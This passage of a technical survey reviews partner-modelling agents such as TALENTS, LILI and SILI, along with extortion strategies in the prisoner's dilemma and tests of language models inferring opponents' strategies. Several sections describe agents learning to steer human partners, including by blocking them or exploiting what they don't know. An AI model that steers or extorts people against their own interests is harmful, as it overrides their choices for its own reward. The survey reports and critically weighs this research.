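where $K$ is the number of clusters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is the sharing rate. With $\eta = 1$, the first formula is the Bayesian update used for listed types. The second is the *fixed-share* step, which collects a fraction $\alpha$ of all the weight and hands it out again equally. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, show that the two steps together amount to Bayesian updating on the assumption that, before each move, there is a probability $\alpha$ that the source of the data picks a new strategy at random.

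With two strategies, A and B, $\eta = 1$ and a sharing rate of 5%, each strategy receives 2.5% at every step, so neither can fall below that. Suppose B is at 2.5% when the partner switches to it, and each new action is nine times as likely under B as under A. The first action raises B to about 20% and the second to about 69%, so B overtakes A after two actions. Without sharing, a long run of play that fitted A could have lowered B to one in a million. B would then need seven such actions to overtake A, because $9^6$ is only about 531,000.

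TALENTS uses a sharing rate of 40% and a learning rate of 0.2. At that learning rate, an observation that favors one strategy 9 to 1 changes the odds by a factor of at most $9^{0.2}$, or about 1.55. With two strategies, even an endless run of such observations would leave the leading strategy at about 64%, and two observations favoring the other strategy would be enough to reverse the lead. The system therefore relies mostly on the partner's last few moves. It also acts on the leading cluster even when the lead is narrow. By contrast, HBA weighs what every type might do, and MeLIBA takes its own uncertainty into account.

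Sharing this much can make the predictions much worse if the partner rarely changes strategy. Koolen and de Rooij give a limit on how much worse they can be than the predictions of someone who always knew which strategy the partner was using. For two strategies and a partner who switches once in 1,000 moves, with $\eta = 1$, the limit is about 23 bits at the best sharing rate, 85 bits at 5% and 740 bits at 40%. Each bit of loss halves the probability that the system gave to the whole sequence of moves. The best rate depends on how often the partner switches, which is unknown in advance. Some versions of the method learn the rate during play, but they take more computation.

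### Results in Overcooked

The designers of TALENTS made Overcooked harder by adding a second recipe, a third cooking station, and orders that expire. They tested the agent with 12 partners it had never met, each with its own tastes. They compared it with GAMMA and with a simple baseline, a single best-response agent that trained directly with the population and used no generated partners or clusters. These are the average scores over the three training populations:

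| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

In Forced Coordination, the simple baseline beat TALENTS whichever population they had trained with. The baseline also won in the first version of the work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), where it scored 70 and TALENTS scored 28 in a somewhat different set-up. In this kitchen, one player has to pass ingredients across a counter to the other. The layout already fixes who does what, so there is less to gain from knowing a partner's habits.

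The designers think the practice partners also contributed to the problem. TALENTS and GAMMA practise with a wide range of generated partners, many of them ineffective or uncooperative. When the two players depend on each other this much, a bad partner means few finished dishes, so the agent gets little reward to learn from. TALENTS makes this worse by choosing partners more often from the lowest-scoring clusters, so it practises even more with partners it learns very little from.

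In Ring, the simple baseline nearly tied TALENTS, 640 to 648, when both trained with the population that had likes and dislikes, the one most like the test partners. The average doesn't show this because the baseline scored only 289 and 336 with the other two populations. A well-matched population therefore helped about as much as clusters and live inference in Ring, but in Open the baseline stayed far behind with every population.

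Another test in Open varied the number of clusters. The agent scored 866 with 11 clusters and 651 with one, which left it nothing to infer. The score of 651 is within the range of GAMMA's scores in this kitchen (574 to 682), so the types seem to account for most of the advantage over GAMMA there. The number of clusters has to be right, though, because with four the agent scored 620, lower than with one.

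The results were closer in a preliminary comparison with two other methods. One of them, E3T, trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and predicts its partner's intentions without sorting partners into types. E3T averaged 549 (standard error 25) and TALENTS averaged 606 (standard error 28), so the difference could be due to chance.

To test the fixed-share step, the designers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one who had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with a version that didn't share weight between clusters. This version never dropped its belief about the first partner, and it earned less in the second half. The halfway swap put it at a disadvantage because, as in the prisoner's dilemma example, an agent without sharing needs about as long to cancel a belief as it took to build it, and the second half was only as long as the first.

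The human study recruited 119 participants online. Each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the simple baseline, in random order. The researchers slowed the agents down because people take only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS as more fluent and more trustworthy than the simple baseline, but the paper reports no significant difference from GAMMA on either rating. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, and the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that about 85 people's scores and just over 60 people's ratings remained. No participant changed partners during a game, so the evidence that TALENTS can adapt to such a change comes from games with artificial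 players.

Whether an agent needs explicit types is still an open question. Kang and colleagues' method doesn't use them. It trains varied partners by penalising them for entering certain situations, which forces them to find other ways to do the task, and then trains one cooperator with these partners. In standard Overcooked with 40 people, the method beat GAMMA and five other methods in all five kitchens, though the researchers didn't test it against TALENTS. The cooperator does learn to predict its partner's actions. In one kitchen, removing this prediction reduced its score with unfamiliar artificial partners from 168 to 142, while removing the varied partners reduced it to 38.

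Ni and colleagues found stronger evidence for using types when the population is large. In the game with Alice and Bob, as the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob stopped adapting and settled on one general way of playing, while a system that trained several specialist Bobs and picked one during the game kept improving. In a difficult Overcooked kitchen, the specialists' lead over a single agent also grew as the researchers increased the pool of training partners from 5 to 75. Both results make sense if types are most useful when partners need incompatible responses. For example, two Alices who use opposite codes need different replies, whereas one cooperator can work with partners who only take different routes to the stove.

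### What the vector means

The vector is trained for prediction, so it can hold anything about the last five seconds that helps predict the next five. This might be a preference for chopping, but it might also be slow reactions or the fact that the partner is halfway through a delivery. It may even reflect a teammate's behavior. If a player keeps waiting at the counter because a teammate is slow, the recording looks like that of a player who likes to wait. The vector doesn't show why a player has a habit.

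The clusters are even less recognisable to a person. K-means groups vectors by distance, and the silhouette score is higher for compact groups, whether or not they have a meaning. Each TALENTS population had 24 partners, and in Open k-means grouped them into 11 clusters. A designer can watch how the partners in a cluster play and name them "the dishwashers", but the name is an interpretation, and the system would work just as well without it.

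How alike two partners look may also be a poor guide to whether they need the same response, so Ni and colleagues group partners by how well they play together. If two pairs each score 200 on their own and 150 on average after swapping partners, their similarity is $150/200 = 0.75$. To recognise a partner's group during a game, their system predicts which of 44 intentions the partner has, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. The system did slightly worse with lists of 11 or 6 intentions, which ignored where things were. Ni and colleagues warn that a coarse list can merge distinct strategies and lead the system to pick the wrong specialist.

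A person who plays like none of the recorded partners still ends up in a cluster because, as with listed types, the weights add up to 1 even if nothing fits. According to the TALENTS paper, fixed-share limits the damage, because an agent that meets a new strategy should do no worse than the best response to the closest known one. But the guarantee covers only errors in predicting the partner, not the score. Suppose a newcomer plays like a known cluster except for leaving finished plates on the left-hand counter instead of the right. The cluster will predict nearly every action correctly, but the cooperator will wait for the plates at the wrong counter.

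The losses that TALENTS already computes could reveal a poor fit. The loss for each cluster is $-\ln p_c$, so guessing evenly among 27 actions would give a loss of $\ln 27 \approx 3.3$. If even the leading cluster's average loss is close to that, the system is predicting this partner little better than chance, whatever the weights are. Koolen and de Rooij describe a related safeguard from the forecasting literature, which adds a "safe" predictor that always gives every outcome the same probability. In a partner model, this predictor could serve as a "none of these" entry, and the agent could switch to cautious play whenever that entry had the highest weight. This wouldn't help with the newcomer and the plates, because almost all of the newcomer's actions are predictable.

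The more direct remedy is to train with partners who resemble people. TALENTS, by its designers' own account, can only truly generalise to newcomers who behave somewhat like its training data. Liang and colleagues mapped human and simulated play in the same vector space and concluded that simulated populations may not cover the range of human players. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives simulated partners reaction delays and imperfect perception, based on research in human physiology. It reports preliminary evidence that, in a version of the game Lunar Lander, these partners play more like people than partners without such limits do.

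People also move out of sight, but TALENTS has to observe each action to score its predictions. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to turn what both players can see into a vector, then train the agent to estimate that vector from its own view alone. A separate network estimates where the hidden partner is. Their agent had the highest average score in three games with restricted views.

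All of these systems use the vector to adapt to a partner. Li and colleagues suggest that a later version of TALENTS could also use it to move partners towards better strategies, which would require a model of how partners respond to the agent.

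## Influencing a partner by predicting how it will adapt

An agent that knows its partner's strategy can respond well to it. If the agent also knows how its response will change that strategy, it can influence the strategy its partner uses the next time they meet. Xie and colleagues built a system that does this, called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), for repeated meetings like those between the self-driving car and the driver with the same commute.

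### How LILI models a changing partner

LILI divides time into interactions, such as one meeting on the road or one shot in air hockey. As in the driving example, the partner's latent strategy changes only between interactions. If $z^i$ is the strategy in interaction $i$, and the trajectory $\tau^i$ lists the agent's states, actions and rewards during it, the latent dynamics $f$ give the next strategy:

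$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the partner's reaction can be partly random. Because $\tau^i$ includes the agent's own actions, the agent has some control over $z^{i+1}$. An earlier system, LILAC, models the next strategy as depending only on the current one, so the agent can predict that strategy but not influence it.

LILI observes neither $z$ nor $f$. It uses an encoder and a decoder, as TALENTS does, but its encoder reads the whole of the previous interaction and predicts the strategy for the next one. Training adjusts the encoder's weights $\phi$ and the decoder's weights $\psi$ to make this total as large as possible:

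$$\sum_{i\ge 2}\,\sum_{t}\,\log p_{\psi}\big(r^i_t,\, s^i_{t+1} \mid \hat z^i,\, s^i_t,\, a^i_t\big), \qquad \hat z^i = \mathcal{E}_{\phi}(\tau^{i-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\phi}$ is the encoder, $\hat z^i$ is the strategy it predicts for interaction $i$, and $p_{\psi}$ is the probability that the decoder gives. The agent's state, action and reward at step $t$ are $s^i_t$, $a^i_t$ and $r^i_t$. The total is high if the two networks, given only the previous interaction, assigned high probability to the states and rewards the agent then experienced. Because the decoder predicts these rather than the partner's moves, LILI can learn about a partner it can't see. The encoder doesn't receive the old strategy $z^{i-1}$, because the trajectory usually contains enough information to infer it.

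The agent's policy takes the predicted strategy as an input, so it can treat a driver who follows differently from one who overtakes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains the policy to maximise the expected value of

$$G^1 + \gamma\, G^2 + \gamma^2 G^3 + \dots, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t} R(s^i_t, z^i)$$

$G^i$ is the total reward from interaction $i$, and $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, makes later interactions count for less.

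### Why influence appears without a reward for it

This formula has no term for changing the partner. Influence appears, as Xie and colleagues put it, "without any explicit reward or encouragement".

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the driver currently avoids the car. The car can block the driver's lane, which earns 1 point and leaves the driver as wary as before. Or it can drive steadily, which earns nothing that day but persuades the driver to follow it from then on, earning the car 3 points a day. A car that counts only today's reward will block the lane every day. With $\gamma = 0.9$, blocking every day is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ points, while earning the driver's trust is worth $0.9 \times 3/(1-0.9) = 27$. Earning trust is better whenever $\gamma$ is above one third.

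To isolate this effect, Xie and colleagues also trained "LILI (no influence)", a version that predicts the partner's next strategy in the same way but maximises only the reward from the current interaction.

The long-run sum makes a difference only if the partner responds to the agent and some of the partner's strategies are worth more to the agent than others. In three of the simulated tasks, a moon-landing game and two versions of a driving game, every strategy was equally useful to the agent, and the two versions of LILI did equally well. When both conditions hold, a designer can't rule out influence by leaving it out of the reward. This also matters for language models trained on user feedback.

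### Trapping a target and steering a striker

In the clearest simulated test, a target sits on a circle and the agent tries to get close to it without seeing it. The target moves one step clockwise if the agent finishes an interaction inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if the agent finishes outside. The agent always starts from the same off-centre point, so some target positions are easier to reach than others.

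A Stanford AI Lab post by the researchers describes what each learner did. Plain SAC, which has no model of the partner, went to the centre of the circle every time, the safest place for an agent that doesn't know where the target is. LILI without influence followed the target accurately wherever it went. The full version of LILI deliberately undershot or overshot, which made the target step back and forth near the agent's starting point. Full LILI's average reward was −0.72, compared with −5.05 for SAC and −0.54 for an agent that could see the target.

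LILI performed fairly well when the target's steps varied at random, averaging about −1.7 even at the highest noise level. It did worse when the target reacted to a longer history. When each move depended on the last 11 interactions, LILI averaged −4.5, not much better than SAC. Xie and colleagues expect people to react mostly to recent events, because human memory and reasoning are limited, but they didn't test this.

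In another experiment, two real robot arms played air hockey. One arm shot the puck to the left, middle or right. The learner controlled the other arm and tried to block the shot without knowing where the striker was aiming. The striker followed a fixed rule and aimed away from where the blocker had last been. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of the shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100, while LILI stopped 91%.

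Blocks on the left earned a bonus, so the blocker had a reason to attract shots there. The striker shot in all three directions equally often against LILI without influence, but shot left 41% of the time against the full version. The striker never aimed in the same direction twice in a row, so no blocker could have pushed that share above 50%. The extra left shots raised the average reward from 1.0 to 1.15 per shot.

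The striker's rule suggests how LILI did it. If a left shot ended up to the left of the blocker, the striker aimed for the middle next, and if a middle shot ended up to the left of the blocker, it aimed left. A blocker that always stands slightly too far to the right, and stops the puck with the left part of its paddle, will therefore keep facing alternating left and middle shots.

This may also be why the method failed with people. LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and human shots were imprecise enough to get past them. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full version on human opponents but found it too brittle, so they used the version that doesn't try to influence its opponent. It blocked 29 of 40 shots (73%) by one expert player, compared with 18 of 40 (45%) for SAC. The player aimed by the same rule as the robot striker, so the trial shows that LILI's predictions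 can still work when a human aims imperfectly. It doesn't show whether LILI can influence a person, or learn how people change strategy when they haven't been given a rule. The pandemic prevented a larger study with at least ten people.

### Rewarding a partner's stability

LILI has no separate reward for influence, so it can also miss chances to influence its partner. The agent has to find a way to change its partner's strategy by chance, then persist long enough to benefit, even if its reward falls at first. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) give the agent a more direct incentive in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*.

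Their example is a beach volleyball game in which the ball keeps falling exactly between two teammates. One of them could try to predict whether the other will go for it, but that is difficult if the other player is indecisive. It's easier to step back every time, so that the teammate learns to take those balls. Their system, SILI, encourages this by adding a stability reward to the task reward:

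$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,R_{\text{stable}}, \qquad R_{\text{stable}} = -d(z^{j}, z^{j-1})$$

Here $d$ measures how much the partner's predicted strategy has changed since the last interaction, and $\beta$ sets the weight of stability. Distances between vectors were noisy, so in most tests SILI sorted strategies into clusters and received a penalty of 1 whenever the partner moved to a different cluster.

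One of the seven simulated tasks shows why the extra reward can help. A speaker uses a code to tell the agent which of three places to go to. If the agent passes near the speaker, the code stays the same. Otherwise, it may change. Passing near the speaker is a detour, which lowers the agent's reward until it has learned the code. SILI began taking the detour after about 250 interactions and then learned the code. LILI discovered the detour after about 1,250 interactions but stopped taking it because its task reward had dropped.

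In one version of the circle task, SILI did best with the weight $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.8. With a lower weight, it didn't learn to stabilise the target, and with a weight near 1, it held the target still but did little to reach it.

Stabilising a partner can also lock in a poor strategy. According to Wang and colleagues, stabilising shouldn't reduce the task reward in the long run if the agent can stabilise at least one strategy that is as valuable to it as any other. Most of their tests met this condition, and all of them used simulated partners who followed simple rules. The condition also covers only what is valuable to the agent, so a volleyball player who hates diving for the ball could end up doing it repeatedly because it suits a teammate.

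### Learning to influence people from recordings

LILI and SILI need hundreds or thousands of interactions with a partner, which is too many for most people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) instead trains agents entirely on recordings of people playing Overcooked together. Its second method also allows a partner's strategy to change during a game, whereas LILI assumes the strategy changes only between games.

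Their first experiment tested whether an agent could learn a way of influencing people that nobody in the recordings had used. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the human player delivered it. None of the 25 recorded games showed a player passing a plate to a teammate. In some, a player put a plate down on a counter, and in others, a player abandoned their plan and picked up a nearby plate instead.

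Offline reinforcement learning can join such pieces. It uses the recordings to estimate each action's long-run reward. If picking up a nearby plate leads to a delivery in one game, the algorithm assigns value to having a plate near that player, and to any action from another game that puts one there. It also lowers its estimates for actions that are absent from the data, so that it doesn't rely on guesses. In a game with a human partner, the trained agent left a plate beside the partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup.

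In the second experiment, soups made only with tomatoes were worth double, and in the recordings only one of the two players knew this. An encoder turned the last four states of the game into an eight-number latent strategy. The agent learned to block its partner when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

Hong and colleagues tested both methods with the same ten people. The first method scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players. The second scored higher than a version of LILI adapted to recorded data, and higher than an agent that received the same recent history but didn't learn a separate model of the partner.

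A high score could just mean that the agent was better at cooking. To check, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second experiment with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and never responded to anything. All the agents then did about equally well, so the advantage with people must have come from how people reacted. They also point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because every game starts with empty pots and early scores would be lower anyway.

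### People keep adapting

People may react differently to the same tactic over time. If a self-driving car repeatedly merges in front of a driver, the driver may brake the first few times and later speed up to close the gap. In LILI's terms, the driver's strategy $z$ and the rule $f$ by which the driver reacts to the car have both changed, but LILI assumes that $f$ is constant.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, treat the person's rule for adapting as another hidden quantity. Their robot considers several ways the person might be adapting, updates the probability of each as it observes the person, and takes all of them into account when planning. Exact planning is practical only for small problems, so for larger ones the designers have to simplify.

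In one study, 11 people interacted with a drone, and in another, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. Each study lasted more than 25 interactions. Earlier methods influenced people in the first few interactions, but the participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. The new method maintained its influence better. The samples are small, but the results are direct evidence that a short test can overstate a system's power over people.

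A robot can also influence someone in order to learn about them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use the example of a person who might be making either pancakes or muffins. Both start with mixing a batter, so a robot that only watches will learn nothing from the first few steps. It learns much more when the person reaches a point where the two recipes require different actions. The robot scores each situation $s$, given the history $H$, by how much the possible goals disagree about the person's next action:

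$$M(s,H)=\sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,H),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,H)\big)$$

where $\bar\pi_{g}$ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if their goal is $g$, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The robot looks several steps ahead and picks actions that lead towards high-scoring situations without delaying the task too much. This resembles the agent in the prisoner's dilemma that had to cooperate to find out whether its partner was playing tit-for-tat.

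Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, in simulation and on physical robots. The method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. However, the robot started with a list of possible goals, and the method assumes that people don't change goals during a task.

Research on people and machines that adapt to each other is still scarce. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works on human-AI collaboration. Neither side adapted in 23 of them, and both sides adapted in only 7.

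### Extorting an agent that adapts

An adaptive agent's own strategy changes by rules that a partner can't see directly but can learn to exploit. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that guarantee a player a fixed multiple of the partner's gains, whatever the partner does. With the payoffs from the earlier example (5, 3, 1 and 0), gains are points above 1, the payoff when both players defect.

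For a multiple of three, the extorter can use the following rule, which looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Extorter's gain | Partner's gain | Extorter's gain minus 3 × partner's | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change in extorter's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
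| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it cooperated in the previous round. These changes must average out to zero in a long game, because the extorter's cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. In every row, the last column is exactly 1/26 of the fourth column, so the fourth column must average out to zero too. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the average scores of the extorter and the partner, this means that

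$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, but the table is enough to check this case. The argument doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so the relation holds however the partner plays.

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The partner then scores $3 \times 7/11 \approx 1.91$ a round, and the extorter scores $(3 \times 7 + 5 \times 4)/11 \approx 3.73$. If the partner always defects, both score 1 a round. The partner therefore does best by cooperating every time, even though the extorter then gains three times as much over the mutual-defection score of 1.

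This is a problem for any agent that infers its partner's strategy and plays the best response, and more accurate inference wouldn't help. If HBA has the extorter's exact rule on its list of types, it will identify the rule, correctly calculate that it should cooperate, and earn 1.91 a round instead of the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson argue that a partner can do better only by treating the extorter as someone who might change. The partner can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, until the extorter offers a fairer split. Refusing achieves nothing if the extorter has fixed its rule and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch". *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which hold out against extortion, can foster fairness and cooperation.

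Real people often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate partner. In an earlier experiment, Hilbe and colleagues paired people with computer strategies for 60 rounds without telling them they were playing a computer. People cooperated half as often with an extortionate strategy as with a generous one, so the generous strategy earned more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew their partner was a computer.

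Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game lasted 500 rounds and the students knew they were playing a machine. It then earned 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for generosity, and the students' cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same. When they didn't know, generosity earned more at either length. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. If so, telling people they are dealing with a machine could make them easier to extort.

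Extorters do badly against each other. If each demands three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that, according to later research, extortionate strategies don't take over evolving populations.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Two fixed extorters end up defecting forever, but the result can differ if each extorter can also be extorted. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1. Each network could adapt "in context", meaning that it adjusted its play to the game so far without changing its weights, which training updated only between games.

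Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple partners with randomly chosen rules. It received no label for the kind of partner it was facing, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves. With this setup, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other under both of the training algorithms that the researchers tried.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps. They first trained a network only against the simple partners, and it learned to identify each partner's rule and play the best response within a single game. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort the frozen network by exploiting how it adapted. With one training algorithm, the new network earned about 1.25 points a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

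Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion made the other cooperate more as the game went on. Training then reinforced that cooperation, because it had earned more than mutual defection. The fixed extorters in Press and Dyson's analysis can't come to cooperate this way, because their rules never change in response to pressure.

Cooperation collapsed in two other versions of the experiment. In one, the researchers told each network at the start of the game whether its partner was another learner and, if it wasn't, what rule the partner followed. The networks no longer had to infer this from the partner's moves, and they ended up defecting against each other. In the other, the networks trained only with other learners, so they had little reason to learn to adapt to different partners. They also ended up defecting.

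More information about a partner can lead to a worse result. Weis and colleagues explain that a network which has to infer its partner's strategy must respond to its partner's behaviour, and this gives the partner a reason to influence it. Other learners gain nothing by cooperating with a network whose behaviour towards them doesn't depend on what they do.

These are small networks playing one simple game, so the result may not carry over to language models negotiating on behalf of users. Even in this game, cooperation didn't always last when Weis and colleagues repeated the last step with their other algorithm. Pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random starting point.

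### When influence is acceptable

Tit-for-tat, the usual example of fair play, belongs to the same family of strategies as extortion. If the extorter in Press and Dyson's formula demands a gain equal to its partner's instead of three times as large, one version of the resulting rule is exactly tit-for-tat, and both players get the same average score. Both strategies reward the partner for cooperating, but they split the gains differently. Objecting to all influence would therefore be a mistake, because an agent that never affected its partner's incentives could not encourage cooperation.

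Influence can benefit both sides in more ordinary cases too. A driver who learns to trust the self-driving car slows down before the roadworks, which is safer for everyone, and the volleyball players stop colliding. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent that has more knowledge than its partner can act as a coach. But they call influence a "double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong model of what people value would coach them towards the wrong thing.

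Whether a partner has benefited depends on the comparison. The extorter's partner earns 1.91 a round, which is more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. An extorter could truthfully claim to have almost doubled its partner's score compared with mutual defection. The fairer comparison is with what the partner would have earned with an equally capable agent that didn't try to take a larger share.

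Sagheb and colleagues count a change in a person's behaviour as influence only if it increases the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. They warn that uncontrolled influence can do harm, for instance if cars that keep cutting in make human drivers more aggressive. People in their studies who learned to avoid or ignore a robot were also protecting themselves from being steered. A robot that can anticipate and overcome this resistance can help people more effectively, but it can also do them more harm.

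The method of influence matters as well as the outcome. An agent can give its partner a new option by leaving a plate nearby, which the partner is free to ignore, or it can remove an option by blocking the way to the onions. Both can raise the team's score, but if the agent had been able to talk, it could have achieved the same thing as blocking by telling its partner that tomato soup was worth double. An agent that relies on its partner not knowing something should have to meet a higher standard than one whose influence would still work after it explained what it was doing.

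People care about how a partner treats them as well as about the score. Mayer and Song (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, compared five AI teammates that adapted to people in different ways. People preferred the more considerate teammates to those that only maximised performance, and seemed to want to make a meaningful contribution. Considerate behaviour didn't necessarily reduce the team's performance, so designers may not have to sacrifice much performance to avoid pushing people around.

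An auditor could train an agent with and without the sum across interactions, as Xie and colleagues did, and compare how well its partners do by their own standards. Those standards are hard to determine because a partner's behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what the partner wants, and influence makes it more ambiguous. After enough blocking, a player who likes onions will go straight to the tomatoes, and an agent that learns preferences from behaviour may conclude that the player preferred tomatoes all along.

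## How well language models infer an opponent's strategy

The agents in the previous sections learned to deal with partners through specialised training. A general language model has to work out how its opponent plays by reading a transcript, such as a list of both players' moves in the last ten rounds.

Suppose the opponent played B in seven of those ten rounds. The model has to detect that B is common, turn this into a prediction (roughly a 70% chance of B next time), and choose the action that has the highest expected payoff given that prediction. A mistake at any step can produce the same bad move, so researchers have to test the steps separately. The models in their studies range from Llama 3.1 (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). All are older than the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better.

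### Looking for the belief

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose activations anyone can read, in three kinds of game. In the matrix games, the model and its opponent choose A or B for up to 30 rounds, and the model has to infer the fixed probability with which the opponent picks A. In a simplified poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on whose is highest. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

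The researchers measured the model's beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or the chameleon's identity, by asking it directly and by training linear probes to predict the same facts from its activations just before it moved. The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

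A probe trained on the correct answers might be doing the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of the matrix games. This predictor did no better than chance at telling which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did much better, so Llama must have done part of that inference. But the predictor estimated the opponent's probability of playing A almost as well as the probe did, because that estimate requires little more than a count of past moves.

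The models' beliefs about their opponent were less accurate when inferring them took more steps. When the two possible opponents differed only in how often they played A, the probes picked the right one more than 75% of the time for the larger models. When each opponent also played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In long games, Llama's early revisions to its beliefs were about as large as Bayesian updating requires, but its later ones were too small. The opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to decode from Llama's activations than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and cheating in the middle.

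### From belief to action

The researchers then calculated what a player would have earned in the matrix games by playing the best response to the belief the probe decoded. This player would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34, and this player would have scored about 97.

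The 95% figure counts any gain, however small, so it makes the problem look more uniform than it is. A model that picks the better action with 90% probability already earns slightly less than one that always picks it. Llama's score of 34 is more informative. The overall finding also held when the researchers considered only each model's most likely action.

Some of this loss is unrelated to inferring the opponent's strategy. The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a player can choose it without any belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 and A earns 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and B earns 7.9 and A earns 4.4 if the opponent plays B. Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the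 best response. Listing B first didn't remove the bias.

A model that fails to act on a belief may therefore still hold it. The models could even state a belief and then play badly against it, since best responses to their stated beliefs also earned more than their own moves. Steering the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy shifted their choices in the matrix games the expected way in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. This is further evidence that the beliefs were present but had little influence. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

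It remains unclear where the information gets lost. A model might hold an accurate belief but translate it poorly into action, or it might choose its actions using another representation that contains only part of that belief. A model can also act well without a decodable belief. In a version of the matrix games where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have worked directly from the payoffs and past moves, without identifying the type.

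The gap is smaller in newer models. GPT-5.4 mini would have done better by best-responding to its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, usually stated more accurate beliefs and had little letter bias. Their belief updates still drifted from the Bayesian standard as games went on, but more slowly.

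### Losing a correct answer

Written reasoning also lets researchers follow a model's belief as it forms. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds against one of five fixed opponents. After every sentence of its reasoning, they measured which opponent the model would name if asked, and whether it would cooperate or defect.

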